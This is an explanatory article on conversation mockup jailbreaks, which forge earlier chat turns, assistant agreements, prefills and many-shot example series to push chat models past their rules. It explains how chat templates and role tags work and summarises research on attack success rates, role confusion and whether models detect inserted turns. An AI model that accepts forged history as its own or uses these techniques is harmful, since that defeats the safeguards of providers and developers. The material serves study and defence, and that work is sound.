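# Conversation mockup jailbreaks: fabricated dialogue history as an attack on language models

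## What a conversation mockup is and how a chat model reads a conversation

In a conversation mockup jailbreak, an attacker gives a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, earlier parts of a conversation that never took place. The invented part usually includes a reply in which the assistant agrees to do something its rules forbid, and the attacker hopes the model will continue in the same direction. The name comes from Microsoft, which lists "Embedding a conversation mockup to confuse the model" among the attacks that one of its security filters looks for.

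*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) defines a jailbreak as any method that gets around a system's safety protocols to unlock something the system would otherwise suppress. The company that provides the model trains it to refuse certain requests, and the developer who builds a product on it adds rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Microsoft uses the term for attacks on either set of rules. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreaking" only for a user's attempt to defeat the provider's safeguards, and "prompt injection" for attacks on an application developer's instructions. Invented conversation turns can be used for both kinds of attack.

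### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, stresses that this is still true of models trained for chat. Software therefore has to convert a conversation into a single text before the model can process it. It does this with a chat template, a fixed format that joins the turns (messages attributed to the user or the assistant) and puts a role tag before each one to indicate who wrote it. Templates differ between models. The guide compares two chat models that were built on the same base model but use different tags, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

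Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* includes a short example conversation. The user greets Claude, the assistant replies "Hello!", and the user then asks for a description of large language models. The model keeps no record of the earlier turns, so the developer's program sends all three messages as a list. A typical template turns such a list into one text, with markers at the start and end of each message that show whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. At the end, the template adds a marker that opens a new assistant turn. The model continues the text from that point, and the user sees the continuation as the answer. Without this last marker, according to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

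In Anthropic's example, the greeting alone came to 12 input tokens. The later request came to 30 because it contained the greeting again, along with everything since.

A stateless API stores no conversation, so the client (the program at the user's or developer's end) sends the whole history with every request. Anthropic's API works this way by default, and OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to keep the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI does this through stored conversations or a reference to the previous response, and Anthropic through a trial feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. The client then doesn't have to resend the old turns, but the model still has to process them, and OpenAI bills them as input each time.

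Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that the history should be trusted context and the newest message untrusted input, yet the model receives both as one sequence. Role tags are supposed to distinguish them. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a user tag should mark outside text that may be hostile and needs a response, while an assistant tag should mark the model's own output, which it can trust and continue. An attacker therefore gains more by passing off text as the assistant's than by simply making a request as the user.

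### Microsoft's category

Microsoft defines the mockup attack as one that uses "user-crafted conversational turns embedded in a single user query" to make the assistant disregard its rules and limitations. These turns usually include a forged reply in which the assistant agrees, but the definition does not require any forged reply. Microsoft's two sample attacks do not clarify this point, since neither contains an invented reply. One demands an unrestricted persona, and the other asks the model to talk only in URL encoding.

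Beside the mockup stand three other classes of user attack:

- Attempts to change the system rules ask for an assistant without restrictions, or tell the model to ignore its instructions and previous turns.
- Role-play tells the model to act as a persona that lacks the usual limits, or ascribes emotions, thoughts and opinions to it.
- Encoding attacks use ciphers, character transformations or unusual styles of output to get around the rules.

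Microsoft's list of document attacks includes all four classes and six others, such as fraud and malware. In a document attack, a third party plants text in an email, file or web page that the model will later process for somebody else. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, explains that the document list includes the whole user list because both kinds of attack can use the same language, although the attacker and the point of entry differ. Microsoft copied the mockup definition word for word, so the document entry still refers to a "single user query", which doesn't fit a web page. It is reasonable to read the definition as also covering an invented dialogue inside a document.

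The mockup category is older than the filter's current name. Han (2023), in *Azure AI Content Safety announces new features for generative AI scenarios*, introduced the filter on 15 November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection, a preview available in two regions, and the mockup definition already had its current wording. Zarfati announced the new name, Prompt Shields, and the extension to documents on 28 March 2024. Prompt Shields became generally available in August 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. It is now part of the guardrails of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications.

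The old name still appears in Microsoft's sample response, where the result for user attacks is in a field called "jailbreak". The field holds two true-or-false values that show whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked the message. It does not name the class of attack, so a developer can tell that the filter reacted but not that a mockup was the cause.

### Three places to put an invented turn

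Microsoft's definition covers invented turns inside a message. An attacker may also be able to add them to the message list as separate entries, or to write the beginning of the assistant's next reply. These three placements require different access and appear differently in the text the model receives, although they look alike to a casual reader of the transcript.

Suppose that an online shop runs a chat assistant. Its system prompt contains a discount code and an instruction not to reveal it to anyone who has not joined the mailing list. A customer who asks for the code outright gets a polite refusal. (Since the shop wrote this rule, Kaya and colleagues would class what follows as prompt injection. The mechanics are the same when the rule is the provider's.)

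In a conversation mockup, the customer types one message that reads like a transcript. In it, a shopper asks for the code, the assistant says it can share it and asks whether the shopper wants it, and the shopper says yes. The template wraps the whole message in a single pair of user markers, which attribute every word to the customer. The speaker labels inside the message are ordinary text. The attack succeeds if the model continues the transcript anyway.

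Wei and colleagues studied this technique because it requires only a text box, and someone who chats through a website can fill in only the message field. The attacker may not even be able to use the template's real markers, because a provider can reject messages that contain them, as OpenAI does, but imitations can be enough. In one harmless demonstration, Wei and colleagues gave ChatGPT a user message containing a made-up exchange in which the assistant's line was a run of letters from a to p. ChatGPT then identified those letters as its own last response.

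A mockup can also arrive in a document. The customer might post the transcript as a product review and wait for the shop's assistant to retrieve it. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 website chatbot plugins they examined collect text from the site without separating the owner's words from those of reviewers and commenters. In a sample of 100 online shops, 13 had chatbots that could already repeat details from customer reviews.

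To forge history, the customer sends the shop's server a message list with three entries: the request for the code, an assistant turn that offers it, and a user turn that reads "Yes, please." The template gives the offer a real assistant tag, so nothing in the finished text distinguishes it from a reply that the model produced. Russinovich and Salem named this version, with a single forged reply, the Context Compliance Attack. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long series of invented exchanges instead.

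The attacker needs control over the message list. A developer with direct access to a stateless API has it by design, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the entire input, as Russinovich and Salem note. A shop's customer should have no such control, since the shop's server can keep the record. But eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested, in use on about 8,000 websites, had the visitor's browser send the history and did not check it on arrival. A visitor could rewrite the request before it reached the server, with no API key. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, so an attacker could add new rules instead of pretending that the assistant had waived the old ones. After the researchers reported the flaw, it was fixed in the most popular plugin, which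 accounted for roughly half of those websites.

A prefill adds a final turn after the customer's question, attributed to the assistant and containing only the words "Of course, the code is". The template leaves this turn open, so the model continues the sentence. The customer has no offer to accept in this version, because the turn already begins the forbidden answer.

Besides control over the list, a prefill requires an interface that accepts an assistant entry in last place. Anthropic permits this only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and later ones return an error. Whoever runs an open model decides whether to allow it, and Hugging Face's library has a setting that does this by removing the marker that would end the turn. Prefills also have honest uses. For example, a developer who wants an answer in a particular data format can supply its opening characters and let the model fill in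 the rest.

### Near cases

Role-play can involve as much invented dialogue as a mockup. The customer might ask the assistant to write a scene in which a careless shop clerk reads out the discount code, and might even supply the opening lines. That customer is openly asking for fiction, whereas a mockup depends on the pretence that the exchange really happened earlier in the same conversation. Microsoft's definitions of the two overlap, because a script written inside a single message to get the assistant to drop its rules fits both. The overlap hardly matters for a filter that returns one flag for all classes, but the distinction matters for understanding the attack, since a model could readily write fiction and still misidentify what it had said earlier.

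In Crescendo, another attack by Russinovich and Salem, the history is by contrast both persuasive and entirely genuine. The user starts with an innocuous question and escalates in small steps, each of which builds on the model's last answer. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) measured the effect on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with the mild goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the swear word, then for a paragraph "using it", and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without the opening question, the rate fell to 17.3%. When they kept all three steps but named the word in the last request instead of writing "it", the rate was below 1%.

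Those figures show how strongly earlier turns can affect the next answer and how much phrasing matters. An attacker who forges history is trying to get the same help from context without having to elicit it from the model. Crescendo falls outside Microsoft's definition because the user wrote none of the assistant's turns. A provider that compared the conversation with its own records would find no discrepancies.

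A developer's example dialogues are the hardest case because they have the same form as forged history. In few-shot prompting, a developer writes several sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. The University of Cambridge course notebook *Keeping track of information* points out that these follow the same alternating pattern as a real chat record. OpenAI's *Conversation state* includes a sample headed "Manually construct a past conversation", built around a knock-knock joke. The shop could also write a dialogue in which an invented customer asks for the discount code and an invented assistant politely declines. That dialogue differs from the attacker's in who wrote it and why, but the model can't see either in the text it reads. A provider that rejected every assistant turn its model had not written would block both the forged offer and the shop's own example.

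## One forged agreement or hundreds of invented examples

An attacker who can invent earlier turns might write a single reply in which the assistant agrees, which may be enough if the model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. The attacker can also write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, relying on the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples. Researchers have measured both approaches, but they count successes so differently that their headline figures are hard to compare.

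### The Context Compliance Attack

The Context Compliance Attack, which Russinovich and Salem described in March 2025, uses a single forged reply. In it, the model appears to make a few remarks on a sensitive subject, say it is willing to go further, and ask a yes-or-no question offering the specific material it should withhold. The attacker then only has to say yes, and doesn't need to search for effective wording. Microsoft has built the attack into PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for testing AI systems.

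The two researchers chose 11 tasks, ranging from instructions for making drugs and weapons to graphic fiction, and ran up to five trials of each on 18 models. They counted a task as completed if any trial produced the restricted content, and checked the outputs by hand. Neither Llama 2 model completed any task. Nearly all the others completed most tasks, usually on the first trial. The hardest task was a sexually explicit scene, which took some models as many as five trials.

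Microsoft's blog version of the study covers 20 models. Its text still mentions 11 tasks, but its tables list only 10. In those tables, eight models completed all ten tasks, and only the Llama 2 models completed fewer than six. Some results conflict with the paper's. For example, the paper records failures for all four OpenAI models on the pipe-bomb task, but the blog records successes. Both versions show the same overall pattern, but these conflicts make any single result weak evidence.

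A more serious problem is that the paper reports no control test of the same requests without the forged turns. Some might have succeeded anyway, such as the requests for a profanity-filled rant about inflation and a story in which a man cuts someone with a blade during a fight. The missing control also makes the Llama 2 result ambiguous, since those models may have refused anything on these subjects, with or without the forged turns.

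The any-of-five rule also raises the scores. A model that complies on 30% of independent trials would complete the task within five trials 83% of the time. The rule can't have mattered much for tasks that succeeded on the first trial, but the published tables don't separate these from tasks that took several. Russinovich and Salem also observed that a model that had complied once discussed related subjects more readily, though they give no figures.

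### How much the forged reply contributes

*Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. An auxiliary model reworded each harmful request to look legitimate, then wrote a mildly harmful reply to it. A follow-up message asked the target model for an alternative or for more detail. With one such dialogue per request, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across eight models. When the researchers sent only the reworded request, the average was still 48.5%, so rewording explains a good part of the success. The forged reply accounts for at most the remaining 30 points in this comparison, because the researchers removed the follow-up message too.

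They also ran the opposite test, keeping the forged reply but leaving the request in its original words. This attack succeeded 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.5% for rewording alone, so they conclude that the forged reply is the main reason the attack works. That holds for the average but not for every model. GPT-4.1 complied with 51.0% of the reworded requests without the forged reply, but only 20.0% of the original requests with it.

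When Miao and colleagues replaced the forged reply with a sentence that only agreed to help, the success rate fell to 40.5%, lower than with no forged reply at all. The follow-up message probably made less sense in this variant because the model had nothing to elaborate on. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the appearance of consent is enough. The forged reply in the Context Compliance Attack also contains more than consent, since it discusses the subject and makes a specific offer. A forged reply that already includes harmful material is also an example of the behaviour the attacker wants, so commitment and pattern learning overlap even with only one invented exchange.

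The effect of context varies widely between models. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared harmful requests with and without a preceding conversation. For requests about illegal activities, the success rate on GPT-4o Mini rose from 0.70% to 33.50% with the conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.10% even with it. On some GPT models, the added history made attempts to obtain offensive content less successful.

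Studies differ on how much it matters whether the invented reply occupies a real assistant turn. Miao and colleagues joined their three pieces into a single user message and lost only about four percentage points, whether or not they labelled the speakers. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. In its automated search, one model wrote simulated dialogues, another scored the target's answers from 0 to 5, and the results guided the next attempt. On four open models, an average of 90% of requests received the maximum score when the dialogue arrived as separate turns, compared with 29% when the same text was in one user message and 9% when only the final request was sent.

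However, the search had selected those dialogues because they worked as separate turns, which gave that format an advantage. The gap was also smaller when scores of 4 were counted as well, with averages of 97.5% and 73.5%. Miao and colleagues did not tune their dialogues on the target models. Together, the two studies suggest that an untuned attack loses little effectiveness when the attacker has only a text box, and that access to the message list helps attackers more if they can search for what works there.

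### Tests on newer models

Microsoft's table records results from early 2025. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which appeared independently in the same month, also used forged assistant replies, but neither can show how later models respond. A second experiment by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues is a better guide to that. They took the 40 dialogues that had earned the maximum score against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on five commercial models. On their scale, a 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use after a little more research, and a 5 means a detailed guide for a novice.

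| Model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

The differences between companies are large, and the two Claude models scored almost the same although Opus is bigger. The researchers think this suggests that training matters more than size. But the dialogues typically began with an invented system message, so the experiment tested more than forged assistant turns. The researchers also didn't test these five models without the invented history. A search aimed directly at one of the five might also have done better than a replay. On gpt-oss-120B, raising the limit from 10 attempts per request to 100 increased the share of requests that scored at least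 4 from 40% to 90%.

Ye and colleagues tested a related forgery on newer models and included a baseline. They added text in the style of a model's private reasoning to the user's message. Across the models they tested, plain harmful requests succeeded 0–4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the rate was 17–52% on the GPT-5 series and above 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models.

All these models now have successors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried other kinds of attack on newer Claude models and found that fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. But robustness did not improve steadily. A single persuasive message worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its update, Fable 5.1. Fable 5's low rates don't show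 that it, or any model after it, would resist a forged agreement.

### Prefill as the limiting case

A prefill is the strongest form of commitment, because the invented agreement is the beginning of the answer itself. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three prefills on three small open models, using 100 harmful requests. Without an attack, every model refused more than 93% of the requests. At least one of the three prefills worked for 22% of the requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B.

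The standard agreeing phrase succeeded 61% of the time on Qwen, and a small change to its punctuation and layout raised this to 98%. Without an attack, Qwen had refused more often than the other models, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee resistance. Gemma often continued the agreeing sentence and then refused in the next one, even when the resulting answer made little sense, so appearing to have agreed influences a model but doesn't force it to comply.

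Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, obtained far lower rates. (Do calls any prefill attack "sockpuppeting", but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis use the word only for a version in which an algorithm optimises the prefill.) Do made a total of 420 attempts on each model, across 14 variants, to obtain malicious code or a hidden system prompt. Among the seven models that accepted a prefill, success ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models in Do's table rejected the prefill, so the attack could not begin. The table therefore lists 10 models, although the article gives the total as 11.

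Part of the discrepancy comes from how each study counted successes. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis counted a request as a success if any of three variants worked, whereas Do counted every attempt, including those with variants that rarely worked. If one of 14 variants always succeeded and the other 13 never did, Do's method would give a success rate of 7%, and an any-variant rule would give 100%.

Counting can't fully explain the difference, however. Even a single prefill succeeded on most requests to Qwen3-8B, while 3.3% of Do's attempts succeeded on the larger Qwen3-32B. The models, requests and methods of judging success all differed, and Do published no rates without a prefill. Both sets of results show that some models resist prefill attacks much better than others, but they don't support a general success rate.

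Do's most effective variants combined both forms of commitment by forging an earlier turn in which the assistant accepted an unrestricted persona, then prefilling the answer to the real request. *Dialogue Injection Attack* describes a workaround for interfaces that do not accept a prefill, in which the attacker forges history so that the model appears to have already produced part of the content. According to Miao and colleagues, the attacker then asks the model to continue with a short message such as "Go on".

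### Many-shot jailbreaking

When an attacker invents hundreds of exchanges, no single one has to persuade the model. In the shop's case, the attacker would write a long series in which customers ask for discount codes, supplier prices and staff passwords and the assistant hands over each one, then add the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed that this becomes practical once a model can read very long inputs. They generated the exchanges with a model that had not been trained to be harmless, shuffled them, formatted them as a dialogue and sent everything as one prompt.

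On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests for violent, hateful or deceptive content, while 256 worked consistently. The success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts tested for such requests. In a test of five models with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five give the undesirable answers. One of them was Llama 2 70B, which later resisted every task in the Context Compliance Attack. This shows that resistance to one forged agreement need not carry over to a long series of examples. It does not prove that examples are the stronger method, because the personality questions were much milder than most of Microsoft's tasks.

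The central finding of Anil and colleagues is a power law that links the number of examples, n, to the probability P that the model gives a particular harmful reply:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the reply is, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that remains however long the prompt becomes. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on log-log axes.

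As an invented example, let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be zero, and let the harmful reply be a single word. With one example in the prompt, the formula gives 8, a probability of about 0.03% for that reply. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the value, so 16 examples give 2, or 14%, and 256 give 0.5, or 61%. An attacker who tried one example and then four would see almost only refusals, even though the probability had risen more than fiftyfold to 1.8%. This is why the researchers measured probabilities as well as counting successes.

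With the same values, if safety training doubled C to 16, the attacker would need four times as many examples to reach any given probability, but could still reach it. If training reduced α to zero, extra examples would not help. A floor, K, would also limit the attack. If K were 1, for instance, the probability could never rise above 37%.

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples without any change to its parameters. Few-shot prompting relies on the same ability. They tested this explanation on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions and found power laws there too. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from both harmful and harmless examples, which makes the attack more of a threat as models grow. The similar curves support the explanation but don't prove it, since different mechanisms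 can produce curves of the same shape.

The researchers also tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes affected C but hardly affected α, and they tended to make the attack more effective. If the attack depended on convincing the model that it had spoken those lines, swapping the labels should have weakened it.

### Pattern or sheer length

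*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation of why more examples help. It treats the model as starting with a probability for each task it might be facing and updating those probabilities with each example. In the simplest version of this idea, safety training might leave the model with odds of 1 to 10,000 that it is in a conversation where the assistant answers anything. If each compliant exchange is three times as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one, nine exchanges multiply the odds by almost 20,000 and make such a conversation more likely than not. Real models learn less efficiently from each example, and the proposed law includes a term for that. In experiments with GPT-2 models, the law was about as accurate as existing scaling laws, so its appeal lies in the interpretation it provides.

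Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, challenge the assumption that the examples teach harmful behaviour. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests. The total length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did one harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times. Even meaningless placeholder text was effective. As prompts grew longer, the success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and recovered near the maximum length.

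Kim and colleagues suggest that harmless exchanges might still teach a general habit of answering every question. Placeholder text contains no answers to imitate, though, so it seems likely that great length weakens safety training by itself. However, these experiments also placed a malicious instruction before the filler. With an innocuous instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have helped the instruction succeed instead of replacing the examples.

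Length alone doesn't explain the earlier results well. Anil and colleagues found that examples only about discrimination failed to elicit deceptive content, while the same number of examples from a variety of other topics succeeded. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent effect of topic. They think the source of the examples may explain the difference, because they used public datasets and Anil's team generated new examples. The two teams also tested different models, so length and topic may both matter, to degrees that vary by model.

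Later results for many-shot jailbreaking are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 48 examples, but the replication was not fully independent because Panickssery had worked on the original study. When Miao and colleagues ran many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline, its success rate averaged 6.7% across their eight models, and it never succeeded on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own attack, which uses a single forged reply, averaged 94.8% when they allowed up to three dialogues per request.

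The baseline in that comparison tested many-shot jailbreaking with relatively few examples. The two Llama 3 models received only 16 because of their short context, and the others received 128, half the number that had worked consistently on Claude 2.0. If newer safety training mainly raises C, 128 examples may be too few. The low scores show that the original method no longer works reliably at these lengths, but they don't show whether a much longer prompt would work.

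## Whether models can tell invented turns from real ones

In tests by Miao and colleagues, a conversation mockup in a single user message worked almost as well as separate turns. This is unexpected, because a model that relied on role tags would treat the mockup as a transcript typed by the user, so it should be easier to recognise than a forged turn with a real assistant tag.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes two ways a model might infer who wrote a piece of text. It might use the content, since a short instruction probably comes from a user and a block of structured data probably comes from a software tool. It might also use the structure, meaning the markers around the text. Structure is reliable only if the model relies solely on the template's reserved tokens to identify where a message starts. A model may instead have learned a looser rule, such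 as using the nearest role marker that seems to open a message. Models generally misidentify the source of text when both its content and its structure are faked, as they are in a mockup.

### The response retrieval test

Wei and colleagues devised a direct test of this in 2024. They started with a real exchange between a user and the model, added a user message containing a second, invented exchange, and asked the model to repeat its most recent reply exactly. In the shop's case, the assistant might have answered a question about opening hours before the customer pasted in an invented exchange about delivery times. A model that followed the role tags would repeat the reply about opening hours.

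The researchers calculated what share of the tokens in the invented reply and in the genuine one appeared in the model's answer. They counted the invented reply as retrieved only if the answer contained more than half of its tokens and less than half of the genuine reply's. They also discarded dialogues that a model failed to repeat even when the turns had proper tags, so the score reflects how well the disguise worked rather than how well the model could remember and copy.

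An attacker may not know the template's real markers or be able to use them, so the researchers had another model propose substitute speaker labels and separators, and kept refining the ones that worked. With the best substitute format for each model, the eight models repeated the invented reply in 82% (InternLM-7B) to 99% (Gemma 2 9B) of cases. GPT-3.5 repeated it more often with a substitute format (98%) than with markers in OpenAI's own format (88%).

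Not every format worked. Vicuna-13B repeated the invented reply 97% of the time when it came with Vicuna's own tags, but only 1% of the time with Llama 2's. So the format affected how these models responded, but many formats worked besides the one their developers had trained them on.

Repeating a line is harmless, and a model might do it without giving the line any authority, so a second experiment is more informative about behaviour. Wei and colleagues inserted two invented exchanges in which the assistant agreed with a stereotype, then asked for the model's opinion of another stereotype. The models often agreed with statements they would normally reject. When the researchers kept the words but replaced the labels and separators with blanks, only Vicuna-13B still changed its answers much, so the effect on the other models depended on the text looking like turns.

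*Dialogue Injection Attack* forges model replies through the API or by typing the chat template's real markers into a user message. After ten queries, it reached success rates of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o.

### Whether it matters who seems to have spoken

If a mockup works because the model mistakes the invented reply for its own, it should work less well when the user admits writing it. Wei and colleagues compared their attack with a role-play prompt that used the same speaker names and messages but openly told the model to continue a conversation supplied by the user.

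| Model | Declared role-play | Invented history |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 53% | 72.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 91.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 39% | 91.0% |
| InternLM-7B | 82% | 73.3% |

The figures show the share of answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. This somewhat overstates success, because some answers agreed to help but then went off topic. On three of the models, the invented history did much better than the open fiction. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's safeguards are weaker when it doesn't identify the text as supplied by the user. They suspect that InternLM-7B was an exception because it is unusually susceptible to fictional framing. When they also replaced the sensitive words in each request with placeholders, the invented history did better on all four models, by about 8 to 16 points.

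The comparison is only suggestive, since the role-play prompt contained an extra instruction that may have made the models more cautious. *Who Flips?* (2026) isolates the effect of attribution better. Seven models received the same argument against an answer, either without a source or with a clause attributing it to the model's own earlier output. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the argument appeared to be their own. The effect had the same direction in every model, though for Llama-3.1-8B it was only half a point. Apparent authorship therefore makes an argument somewhat more persuasive, but the effect is much smaller than most of the gaps in Wei's table. The experiment also measured changes of answer rather than refusals, and attribution may not affect both in the same way.

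### Role probes and role confusion

All of these tests infer how a model interpreted a text from what it wrote next. Ye and colleagues instead examined the model's internal state. As a model processes a token, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that encodes the information it has computed about that token so far. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from those numbers, and a role probe predicts which role the text belongs to.

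To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each. They tagged one copy as a system message and the others as user text, assistant text, tool output and the model's private reasoning. Because the words were identical in every copy, the probe could learn only the trace that the tag leaves in the hidden states. With real conversations, it could have learned to recognise writing styles instead, since users mostly ask and assistants mostly explain. For any new token, the trained probe gives the probability of each role.

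The researchers applied their probes to a conversation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, which contained the user's questions, the model's private reasoning and its replies. They processed the conversation once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with all of it inside a single pair of user tags. The table shows the average probability the probes gave to each text's original role.

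| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Private reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The text in the last column is in effect a conversation mockup without speaker labels. Although every passage was in user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as the user's text and the replies only 1%. Since the probes had learned only the effect of tags, the most likely explanation is that the model represents "tagged as the assistant" and "sounds like the assistant" in much the same way. When the tags and the style conflict, the style has more influence. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

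They repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models, this time with everything tagged as tool output, which is how a document often reaches a model. Text in the assistant's style still scored 85% to 98% as the assistant's. However, each model had written that text itself, so an attacker's imitation might score lower.

Typed labels also affect the probes' readings. The researchers hid one command in web pages with 212 different framings, then ranked the framings by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. Framings that simply labeled the text as the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. This helps explain why the plain speaker labels in a mockup can work.

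### From confusion to compliance

Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when role confusion was stronger. They tested this mainly with their forged-reasoning attack, sorting 626 attempts by how strongly the probe identified the forged passage as the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded in 9% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. When the command was hidden in web pages, success rose from 2% to 70% as the model represented the command more strongly as the user's.

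When the researchers had another model rewrite the forged reasoning in ordinary prose, with the same argument, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. But absurd justifications, such as the user having a lucky coin, worked about as often as plausible ones. A model that was weighing the text as a user's claim should have rejected the absurd justifications, so it seems to have treated them as conclusions it had already reached.

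This is good evidence that style affects compliance and that the probes detect something relevant before the model starts writing, but it is weaker evidence about forged replies. Private reasoning has a distinctive clipped style, and models learn to act on its conclusions, so a forged reply may influence the model less even if the model accepts it as its own. Ye and colleagues measured only how the models represented text in the assistant's style, not whether that text made an attack succeed. They also probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters.

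Tags do seem to retain some influence beyond that of style, since the dialogues of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues worked better in separate turns than inside one user message. Role confusion also cannot fully explain many-shot jailbreaking, which still worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the speaker labels. It best explains mockups that depend on one forged reply.

### When models notice

Some recent models can tell that a reply in their history isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish detection from resistance. A model detects inserted text if, when asked afterwards, it correctly says that someone inserted text into its earlier output. It resists the text if its final answer moves away from it and back towards what the model would normally have said, whether or not it mentions anything odd.

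Harmful requests are a poor test of whether models can tell invented turns from real ones, because a model might reject an inserted reply for its content without recognising it as foreign. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option. This text was a piece of reasoning, the opening words of the answer, or a harmless form of forged history, in which the user asked for one final answer after a complete earlier reply.

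Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. It detected inserted reasoning most often and invented earlier replies least often. After an invented reply, it returned to its own preference about a third of the time, but in most of these cases it did not identify the reply as foreign when asked. In one example, the invented reply favoured blockbuster games, but Opus 4.5 chose indie games, its usual preference, as its final answer. In roughly 63% of cases, it neither detected the invented reply nor departed from it.

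A model can also detect inserted text without resisting it. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer, Opus 4.5 followed the inserted preference but later identified the text as foreign in 28% of cases. Across all eight models tested, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. Four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing but still sometimes resisted.

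Detection and resistance depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. The detection result fits the findings on role confusion, where style was also the evidence of authorship. A good imitation of the model's style removes the main clue that a turn was forged.

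### How far noticing would help against an attack

These detection rates come from asking the model directly. With more explicit questions and room to reason, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the inserted pieces of reasoning. Warning models in advance also increased both detection and resistance, but it caused more false alarms. An attacker will not question the model about its history or warn it. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models simply to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted, and only rarely. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, similarly describes the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

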